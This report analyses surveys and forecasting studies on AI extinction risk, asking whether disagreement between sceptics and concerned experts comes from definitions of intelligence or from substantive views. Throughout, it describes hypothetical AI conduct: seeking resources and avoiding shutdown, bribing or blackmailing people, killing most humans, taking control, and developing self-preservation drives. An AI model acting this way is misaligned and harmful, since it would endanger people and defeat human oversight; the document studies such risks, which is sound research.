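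This question doesn't contain the words "intelligence", "AGI" or "superintelligence", and it is close to the kind of sentence Chalmers's method calls for. The groups still disagreed by 405 years. Differences in how they read the question could explain some of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. For example, some sceptics thought humans and AI might gradually merge, and it isn't clear whether AI would then have displaced humans.

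To find out why someone might expect powerful AI by 2100 but expect humans to stay in charge until 2450, Rosenberg and colleagues looked through the sceptics' written reasons and interviewed three of them. One reason was that there may be a "long tail" of important tasks that still need people, as there had been with self-driving cars. An AI could exceed humans in more than 95% of domains and still depend on them for the rest.

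The sceptics and the concerned participants disagree about facts. Both can accept that a system meets the definition and still disagree about how long AI will take to master the last few percent of tasks, or how much control those tasks give to humans. People can still picture different systems, because the definition covers both one that barely passes the threshold and one that is better than humans at everything. But if a sceptic expects AI to stay near the threshold for centuries and a concerned participant expects it to move past the threshold within a few years, they disagree about timelines.

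Some sceptics also thought AI would need strong physical abilities before it could take control of resources. They cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills that are easy for humans are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. The definition covers only cognitive performance, so participants could agree that powerful AI would arrive without expecting capable robots. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Quentin (all participants' names are aliases), answered that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do much of what it needed through computer systems. Whether an AI needs robots to be dangerous is again a question about the world, and adding physical skills to the definition wouldn't answer it.

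The arguments about "sentience" are harder to classify. The word usually means the capacity to have experiences, but Gus, a sceptic, described extinction as a risk from sentient superintelligence and added, "you might just call it independent agency". Another sceptic, Flint, thought that "super-sentient" AIs with a major physical presence in our lives would have to come first. The concerned group's main arguments don't require an AI to feel anything, but someone who took "sentience" in its usual sense could easily think the two sides were arguing about consciousness.

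This confusion is partly verbal, and we can remove that part by avoiding the word "sentience". If Gus means agency, the claim is that larger versions of existing kinds of AI model won't pursue goals of their own, and that new ideas will be needed. Ume, a concerned participant, disagreed and thought that clever combinations of existing methods, with more computing power, could be enough for superintelligence. Clarifying "sentience" would make the dispute easier to follow but wouldn't end it, because they still disagree about what it would take to build a dangerous system.

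When the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side, one participant, Stella, wrote that arguments for AI risk often rely on "vague, ambiguous concepts" and gave "intelligence" as an example. Stella belonged to the concerned group and was listing a point in the sceptics' favour. The sceptics' own answers that Rosenberg and colleagues quote focus on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everybody and how little evidence there is. If a confused concept of intelligence were the sceptics' main reason for low estimates, we would expect more of them to have said so.

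The study didn't collect the sceptics' estimates of how likely superintelligence was by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project lists their timelines to superintelligence, "suitably defined", as a question for future research. Those estimates would make a big difference to how we explain the gap. Suppose all the risk comes from superintelligence and, to use invented figures, the median sceptic gives it a 1% chance of arriving by 2100 while the median concerned participant gives it 80%. The chance of catastrophe given superintelligence would then be 12% for the sceptic and 25% for the concerned participant, and timelines would explain most of the disagreement. If both gave superintelligence a 50% chance, the figures would be 0.24% and 40%, and timelines would explain none of it.

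Neither result would show that the definition of superintelligence caused the disagreement. That would require evidence that the two groups expected similar machines but called them different things. Their displacement dates suggest that they expected very different machines.

### The four drivers

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four disagreements that seem to explain much of the gap. The groups disagree about how long it will take AI to become far more capable than humans in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Rosenberg and colleagues drew this list from the forecasts and from what participants wrote. They didn't measure how much each disagreement contributes, although some of their numbers can be used to make rough estimates.

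The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would become far more capable than humans. The sceptics thought that new breakthroughs would be needed, that development would take longer than planned, and that businesses would adopt the technology slowly. The concerned group expected AI to speed up AI research, so the step from human-level systems to much more capable ones might be short.

This disagreement depends on whether AI that can do research would cause an explosion in progress. Kim, a sceptic, pointed out to Xander, from the concerned group, that many technologies help to produce more of themselves without causing an explosion. Trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim also argued that a shortage of clever people wasn't holding AI companies back, since the world has millions of them and each company employed only a few hundred researchers. An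 AI that could do research at about the same cost as a human might therefore not change much.

Xander replied that economic growth has historically depended on having more people to invent things, and that AI could restart this process much faster, because building a data centre takes less time than raising a child. Finding and training talented researchers is slow, while copies of an AI model would be cheap to run. Kim wasn't convinced, because Google could afford to hire many more AI researchers and had chosen not to. Dean, another sceptic, added that data centres take time and money to build.

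Kim had already granted that things would be different if AI researchers became much more cost-effective than human ones. Relative cost, which people can measure, is therefore a crux for the two of them, and they could have had the whole argument without agreeing on what intelligence is.

**Whether AI systems will have dangerous goals.** The long-term survey divided extinction by 2100 into three routes, all of which involved powerful AI as the survey defined it:

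| How extinction happens | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 800 |
| Powerful AI causes it without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Humans use powerful AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 18 |

The groups' estimates were much closer when the intention came from humans than when it came from the AI. The groups used the same definition of powerful AI in all three cases, and had given nearly the same probability that such AI would arrive. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about what powerful AI would try to do. Some sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, and the definition allowed for either.

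The concerned group's best argument on goals is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an AI similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. An AI could therefore harm people without hating them, because they were using materials it needed or could interfere with its plans. Stella argued that limiting an AI's goals wouldn't reliably prevent this, because even an AI with limited goals can have reasons to seek power. Sooner or later, someone would also build an AI with an unlimited goal, and systems that were safe only because they were restricted might be too weak to stop it.

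The sceptics often answered that only a small fraction of the enormous set of possible goals involves getting rid of humans. This doesn't really answer the argument, because instrumental convergence is supposed to make an AI dangerous even when its goal has nothing to do with humans. Their stronger reply was that the theory shows such behaviour is possible but not that it is likely, and in 2023 they had seen no convincing demonstration of it. Ash, a sceptic, noted that violence is risky and uses up resources, which is why even predators choose carefully when to attack. An AI that could get what it wanted by working with people might have little reason to fight them. Another sceptic expected AI to pick up human values because it would learn from human data. Stella doubted this, since a system can copy what people do without sharing the mental processes behind it, and might then behave differently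 in new situations.

I think the sceptics are right that nobody can derive a probability from instrumental convergence alone. But their own argument from the number of possible goals has the same problem, because developers don't choose goals at random.

A particular idea of intelligence did appear in one of these debates. The sceptic called Blake objected to the assumption that an AI could understand the world magnificently and still use its power to consume resources for some narrow purpose, calling it "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". Blake thought this didn't fit the traits of the most intelligent people and animals. Mitchell's view that greater intelligence should bring greater insight is similar. Someone who defines intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals would probably reject Blake's objection.

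A moderator asked Blake to suppose that developers built AGI in 2050 by reinforcement learning, training it through trial and error to get as much reward as possible. The moderator then asked whether this made it more likely to be an agent that pursues one goal at any cost. Blake said no, based on that information alone, and mentioned not knowing enough about the technical details. Blake also expected the people who did know them not to be collectively suicidal. Blake's idea of intelligence may have made the danger seem less plausible, but replacing it with a description of how developers trained the system didn't change the forecast.

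The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, which is 32 times the sceptics' median of 1%. For existential catastrophe the ratio was about 167, so disagreement about whether AI could kill the last survivors explains part of the gap.

If we assume that any existential catastrophe would begin with AI killing 60% of humans within five years, we can estimate the chance each group gave of an existential catastrophe once that had happened. The sceptics' medians imply 12% (0.12% / 1%), and the concerned group's imply about 63% (20% / 32%). The groups therefore differ by a factor of 32 on the chance that AI will kill most people, and by a further factor of about 5 on the chance that humanity would then be unable to recover. The estimate is rough because a slower catastrophe might not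 kill 60% of people within any five-year period.

Blake compared killing every human to exterminating cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but have never tried to hunt down everywhere on Earth. Riley, from the concerned group, thought an AI willing to kill 60% of people probably wouldn't take care to spare the rest. It might want their energy and materials, or kill them as a side effect of large building projects. Blake and Riley meant the same thing by "extinction", and their arguments are about what an AI would do and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

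The sceptics tended to think society would notice the danger and act. They gave a median chance of 20.4% that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, for reasons such as cost or a coordinated decision. The concerned group gave 4%. Zoe, a concerned participant, worried that the economic value of AGI would make countries less willing to coordinate on safety, since having the best models would be a strategic advantage.

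During the study, one concerned participant halved their risk estimate, from 60% to 30%, although the meaning of "AI" had not changed. They did so partly because growing public attention to AI risk made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely. This is some direct evidence that expectations about a slowdown affect risk estimates.

### How the definition of catastrophe changes the gap

The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. A collapse would count only if annual world GDP stayed below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without advances in AI made after 2022.

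At least one sceptic's estimate depended on working out which disasters would count. The sceptic first gave 0.1%, then raised it to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a disaster this century would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. They later lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they calculated that a GDP below $1 trillion would mean the death of at least 85% of the population. These changes are tiny in absolute terms but large relative to the estimate.

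The effect can be larger for people who think AI is likely to take control. A takeover that left many millions of people alive in a functioning economy wouldn't count, even if humans never regained control. The most worried participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to this possibility. An AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, for instance, or might keep humans alive to trade with distant aliens. The participant tentatively put the chance of a takeover without extinction at 10%. They had mainly changed their view of what would happen to humans after a takeover, though someone reading only the forecasts might think they had become less worried about losing control to AI.

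The February 2026 poll would have counted such a takeover, because it included permanent human disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its summary that the project's definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad, and that a better definition could make forecasts more useful.

The long-term survey shows what happens with a much broader definition. It grouped together the three kinds of extinction, a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, and two outcomes in which median well-being drops below 4 out of 10, either because people misuse AI or because of AI itself. For comparison, the median country scored about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when any of these outcomes would first happen:

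| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 30% chance of a bad outcome for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6% rather than 30%, because a group's medians don't have to add up the way one person's probabilities should. The groups differ mainly over when the harm will come. The concerned group puts most of its probability before 2100, which fits with its expectation that AI will displace humans by about 2045. They think the worst danger is probably over if humanity survives the arrival of such AI, while the sceptics expect the risk to last much longer.

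Broadening the outcome accounts for much of the reduction. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 167 times the sceptics', but for the broader set of outcomes with the same deadline, it was less than five times as high. Extending the deadline to 3023 lowers the ratio to about 1.3. Taking account of the arrival of powerful AI left the ratio almost unchanged. For these participants, the definition of "catastrophe" mattered far more than whether AI would meet a shared definition of "powerful".

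However, the broader definition alone slightly widened the gap in percentage points, from about 20 for existential catastrophe to 27 for the broader set before 2100. The gap fell to 10 points only with the longer deadline. Someone deciding how urgently to act this century would still get very different advice from the two groups.

They also seem to have had different harms in mind. The sceptics gave a median of 4% to very low well-being before 2100 caused by people misusing AI, for example through a global surveillance state, and 2.5% to very low well-being by then caused by AI without human direction. Those two outcomes account for most of their 7.6%. The concerned group thought both less likely, at 2% and 1%, and thought extinction much more likely. So at least part of the similarity between the two groups' totals over 1,000 years comes from adding up the probabilities of different harms.

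The concerned group was more worried about AI than the sceptics, but also more hopeful. Its median estimate was a 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would be widely deployed and well-being would be above 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% for the sceptics. The sceptics gave more weight to a middling future, with well-being between 4 and 8, at 25.5% against 10%. Both groups expected AI that met the same definition, but the concerned group expected it to change the world much more, for better or worse.

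## Surveys of AI researchers in which the wording was varied

All 22 people in the collaboration read the same definition of powerful AI, so nobody could tell how a different one would have changed their forecasts. AI Impacts has come closer to testing this by randomly assigning researchers different wordings of similar questions. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the latest round, sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

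The 2023 round had more respondents, 2,778, and its published results compare the wordings in detail. Its forecasts are three years old and AI has advanced a lot since, so they are more useful now as an experiment on wording than as predictions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. An earlier preprint with the same title, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives more detail on some of the questions.

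The surveys at first sampled authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted took part. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. For 2023, AI Impacts expanded to six conferences and journals, wrote to every author whose address it could find, and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of those contacted responded.

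Each respondent answered only some of the questions and saw a randomly assigned wording, so a large difference between the answers to two wordings probably comes from the questions rather than the respondents.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." *Full automation of labour* is possible when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

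In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first question and 774 the second. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance of each:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged all the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, rather than simply taking the middle answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement calls.

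Averaging can also make a small difference of opinion look like a large difference in dates. Suppose half of a group is certain that machines will do every job by 2040, and the other half is certain they won't before 2150. The group's average probability reaches 50% in 2040 and stays there for at least 110 years. If one person moves from the first half to the second, the average doesn't reach 50% until 2150 at the earliest.

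The gap was much smaller at the 10% level than at the 50% level. In 2023, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. But the wording made about the same proportional difference at both levels. Full automation was 3.5 times as far away as high-level machine intelligence at the 10% level (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times as far away at the 50% level (93 years against 24).

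The order of the dates is strange as well as the size of the gap. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so full automation can't come later. For any year $t$,

$$P(\text{full automation by } t) \geq P(\text{high-level machine intelligence by } t)$$

The researchers' combined forecasts broke this rule in all three surveys.

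A job doesn't seem to be more than its tasks, because deciding what to do next is also something workers do and so seems to count as a task. If one machine could write a lawyer's contracts and another could interview the clients, but no machine could decide which of these to do next, machines still couldn't do every task. thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. Respondents who took "every" literally should have given the "every task" definition the later date, if they gave the two definitions different dates at all.

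### Why were the dates so far apart?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know, but they and the earlier preprint suggest several explanations. We can check some of them against the other results.

Only the question about high-level machine intelligence asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the question about full automation may have allowed for wars or other disasters, but few can have been pessimistic enough for this to explain the whole gap between the answers. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence gives it a probability of about 30% by 2037, while the probability of full automation by then was 10%. Even if a disruption would rule out full automation entirely, the probability of a disruption by 2037 would have to be at least two in three to reduce 30% to 10%.

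Another possibility is that people thought of occupations as involving physical work and of tasks as mostly mental. But the respondents didn't expect physical work to take anywhere near 93 years. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of 17 years, or about 2040, for AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. Harder physical jobs could take longer, but they would have to take several times as long for this explanation to be right.

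The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before people gave a date for full automation, they had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to go and predict when machines could do it. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. (The largest group of answers named computing and mathematical jobs, which is the respondents' own line of work.)

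Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility, since it is natural to picture the automation of an occupation as people losing their jobs, which depends on employers, customers and laws as well as machines. Either of these last two explanations could be right. The survey can't distinguish between them because AI Impacts never gave a random group the full-automation question without the questions about particular jobs.

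In either case, people who read nearly the same definition pictured quite different events. This is a problem even for the studies in which opponents shared a definition.

Changing only the answer format also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, although both had read the same definition. A difference between two groups' dates therefore doesn't show that they mean different things by "intelligence". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts these framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

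Separate surveys are even harder to compare. In the February 2026 poll of safety leaders, about half of the respondents' median dates for AGI fell between 2032 and 2037. These dates are much earlier than either date in the 2023 survey and much closer together than the 2023 respondents' dates. The poll's lower threshold, 90% of roles, may partly explain this, but the respondents were also different people who had seen over two more years of progress. Without randomly assigning respondents to definitions, researchers can't separate the effect of a definition from the effect of who is answering.

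Many AI researchers don't seem to notice how much their forecasts differ. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although individual forecasts varied widely. This fits Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument about an illusion of consensus, but respondents may also have been right about the typical researcher's view and unaware of the extremes.

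### The questions about extinction

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. The first asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second was one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

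| What respondents estimated | Number | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

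The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. About one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

These answers are inconsistent in the same way as the dates. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes it. Yet the median was twice as high for loss of control, and the mean was higher too. AI Impacts found the same thing in 2022, when the medians were also 5% and 10%, so the inconsistency is probably not a fluke. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong may raise estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

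The first question produced the lowest mean, which is also odd. An "extremely bad" outcome includes extinction and could include other disasters, and respondents were assuming that very capable AI would exist, so their estimates should have been higher. Perhaps they assigned less probability to the worst outcome because they had to spread 100% over five outcomes.

The 100-year deadline made little difference. Either the respondents thought most of the danger would come within a century, or many of them didn't adjust their answers for the deadline. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, by contrast, put most of their probability of a bad outcome after 2100.

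It also isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that some wrote about harms other than extinction, and that researchers often seem more worried about those. All three of the later questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so readers can't tell from the answers how likely respondents thought extinction alone was.

### Wording compared with disagreement between people

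The three later questions let us estimate how much of the variation in risk estimates comes from their wording. If wording $j$ has $n_j$ respondents with mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, and $m$ is the mean of everyone's answers, the share of the variance that comes from differences between the wordings is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_j n_j (m_j - m)^2}{\sum_j n_j (m_j - m)^2 + \sum_j n_j s_j^2}$$

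The standard deviations were 23, 26 and 22.2 percentage points, in the order of the table. These give an $\eta^2$ of about 0.006, so the wording accounts for less than 1% of the variance. The rest is variation among people who read the same wording.

Variance gives a lot of weight to very high answers, so it may hide proportional differences between low ones, but the spread in the middle of the group leads to a similar conclusion. For the plain question about future AI advances, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles was 19 percentage points. The lower quartile can't be above the median of 5%, so the upper quartile was between 19% and 24%. That is at least 4.8 times the lower quartile, and about 20 times if the lower quartile was 1%, whereas changing the wording only doubled the median.

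The 69-year gap between the dates can't be compared directly with the gap between 5% and 10%, but the proportional changes can be. The choice of definition multiplied the time until human-level AI by almost four, and the answer format doubled it. The wording of the extinction questions at most doubled the median risk. So wording affected dates more than risk, though the difference is smaller than it first appears.

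For explaining the gap between optimists and pessimists, the more important comparison is between the effect of wording and the differences among people. Doubling an estimate of one in a thousand gives one in five hundred, which is still fifty times lower than one in ten. The gap in the 2023 collaboration was even wider. A wording effect of the size found here would explain very little of either gap, even if every pessimist had answered the most alarming version of the question and every optimist the least alarming.

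### Do the questions assume the danger?

All four questions mention extinction, so comparing them can't show whether mentioning it raises people's estimates. Thomas Dietterich's complaint was partly about this. He also told Scientific American that some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts, and that almost any answer to these questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

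The survey allows a partial check on the second complaint. Only the first question makes that assumption, and it produced the lowest mean. Dropping the assumption didn't make respondents less worried, although the questions also differed in other ways.

Another machine-learning researcher, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Van Erven objected that the survey doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when it would be able to do it. This objection is close to the definitional explanation, because respondents who fill in those details themselves may imagine different machines. Specifying a mechanism wouldn't necessarily lower their estimates, though, since the only question that named one, loss of control, had the highest median.

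A comparison of two other surveys gives some evidence that framing matters. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that asked 327 computational linguists to agree or disagree that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. In the AI Impacts survey a year later, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, assuming high-level machine intelligence. Most people would call something with a 5% chance plausible, so the two results seem to conflict. The respondents came from different fields, and only the linguists' question set a time limit, but some of the difference may come from asking for a yes or no instead of a number.

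Critics also worry about who answers. People concerned about AI risk might be keener to take part, and those who find the subject silly might refuse. AI Impacts replies that:

- its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know they would be asked about extinction;
- about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have left in protest once they saw the questions;
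- respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

The last reply is the most convincing. If campaigners had produced the result, it should have disappeared once AI Impacts looked only at people with no particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts also considered a worst case in which the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question, and found that the medians would still have been 5%.

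But these checks mostly concern people who at least opened the survey, and 85% of those contacted, including Dietterich, didn't take part. An informal poll suggested that objections of this kind might account for about a tenth of refusals, though AI Impacts calls the poll tiny and doubts that the share is so high. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the sample because AI Impacts didn't invite people from the main conferences on AI and ethics. Including them might have changed the results in either direction.

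None of this would do much to support the definitional explanation. Bias in who takes part could make the 5% median too high or too low for AI researchers as a whole, but it wouldn't explain why participants who read the same question gave such different answers.

### The missing experiment

AI Impacts varied the definition of human-level AI in its questions about dates, and the cause and deadline in its questions about extinction. It never asked one random group about the risk from high-level machine intelligence and another about the risk from fully automated labour or superintelligence, so its results don't directly measure how much the definition of AI affects risk estimates. A 2025 survey couldn't make this comparison either, because it gave everyone the same definition.

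Specifying how capable the AI is could have a larger effect than the other wordings. Three of the four questions about very bad outcomes refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", which leaves people free to imagine anything from a better chatbot to a superintelligence. Even the definition of high-level machine intelligence sets only a minimum. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching that minimum, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Two people who assumed that high-level machine intelligence existed could therefore have agreed on what the definition means but imagined very different machines, because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve afterwards.

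A 2019 survey by a different team allows a rough comparison, because it questioned researchers from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022 but defined human-level machine intelligence more loosely. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), its main definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas AI Impacts required every task. Grace and colleagues report that the 2019 respondents gave a median chance of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

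It makes sense that people would worry less about a less capable machine, and the 5% results before and after 2019 make it less likely that researchers had become more relaxed over time. However, nobody assigned the two definitions at random, and a median this low can depend on whether a few people near the middle write 2% or 5%. These are also conditional forecasts, which can change with the definition while the overall risk estimate stays the same. Even if the definition caused the whole difference, it changed the median by a factor of 2.5, much less than the disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

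## A 2025 survey that fixed the definition and found a divide over agency

In the 2025 survey, Field gave every respondent the same definition of AGI, then asked how far they agreed with common reasons for worrying or not worrying about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and just under a tenth were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

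Field defined AGI as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced capabilities. The definition comes from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Bensinger's definition requires very high scientific ability but, unlike OpenAI's definition or Legg and Hutter's, neither requires nor rules out agency. A system that answered scientists' questions brilliantly but did nothing else would qualify, and so would one that ran its own laboratory. Respondents using this definition could therefore still disagree about agency.

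The survey's nine statements came from earlier interviews in which Vael Gates put the standard arguments for AI risk to AI researchers and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the objections and counterarguments, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Using objections from interviews is better than guessing what sceptics think, but an objection that someone raises on hearing an argument may not be the reason they were already unworried.

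### Two sets of beliefs

Field calculated how strongly the answers to different questions correlated and drew the correlations as a network. A line joins two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant, and thicker lines mean stronger correlations. The network covers the five statements with the strongest correlations, along with respondents' views on how soon we should build AGI.

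Three of the statements belong to what Field calls the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective: future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and catastrophic risks are generally overstated. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the others and to want AGI sooner. The "AI as an uncontrollable agent" perspective is that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

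These are the average ratings before respondents read anything about AI safety:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
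| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers differed much more from the other groups about turning AI off than about whether it would be a tool. The groups barely differed on the statement about self-preservation, although it helps define the "agent" perspective. The safety researchers' averages are very imprecise because the group had only seven people.

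Field concludes that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, but the network only shows that certain answers go together. The same pattern would appear if experts were spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most somewhere in the middle. The ratings of the "tools" statement look more like this single scale. Their standard deviation was 1.07. It would have been about 1.4 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five answers, and 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, so many people must have chosen answers near the middle.

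*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Luye Bao and colleagues grouped people instead of statements. They found five groups. The largest, with 41% of the scientists, thought AI had both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were positive about AI, and 9.5% were sceptical. The groups reflect views of risks and benefits, not of goals or shutdown, so they don't directly contradict Field, but they make a simple division into two camps less likely.

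### What the shared definition settled

Only two of the nine statements use the term "AGI". One is that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 42% agreed. People who expect AGI in the same year could still disagree about this, because they may differ on what is worth worrying about. The other, that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, is a more straightforward prediction. Safety researchers mostly agreed with it and the other groups mostly didn't, although all of them had read the same definition. This is the survey's best evidence that people who share a definition of AGI still disagree about AGI itself.

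The statements about goals and control refer to "future AIs", "our AIs" or "sufficiently advanced AIs", so respondents may have imagined very different systems, as they may have in the AI Impacts surveys. One respondent complained that people assume warnings about catastrophe refer only to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some of the apparent disagreement about control could therefore be over what these terms refer to.

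Field also didn't survey a comparison group without a definition, so we can't tell whether the definition reduced disagreement. O'Donovan and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and deliberately left "AGI" undefined. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable and a quarter disagreed. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. So even without a shared definition, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name these dangers, though nearly all of them named something else.

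Overall, only about 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues take the answers as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, which is close to Field's "tool" perspective. But the 3% doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still be more worried about misinformation.

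Field's ratings have a similar problem. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, since a person who puts the risk at 5% may think it deserves attention and also think Yampolskiy's 99% is absurd. Because Field asked for agreement rather than probabilities, which Grace and colleagues report from the AI Impacts survey, the results can't show how many percentage points of anyone's risk estimate depend on their view of agency.

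### Are "tool" and "agent" rival definitions?

Someone who favours the definitional explanation could reply that "tool" and "agent" are two conceptions of an intelligent system. On this view, giving everybody a definition of AGI only moved the disagreement to different words. Field attributes some of the disagreement to differences in how experts conceptualize AI itself, which partly supports this reply.

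We can apply Chalmers's method again and bar the words "tool", "agent" and "intelligence". The statement about turning AI off contains none of them, and it produced one of the widest gaps between safety researchers and everyone else. The phrase "goals of its own" is less clear. A chess program tries to win in some sense, and people may disagree about whether that is a goal, or whether the goal belongs to the program or its programmers. We can bar "goals of its own" too, and ask whether a system with an unfinished task would interfere with an attempt to shut it down.

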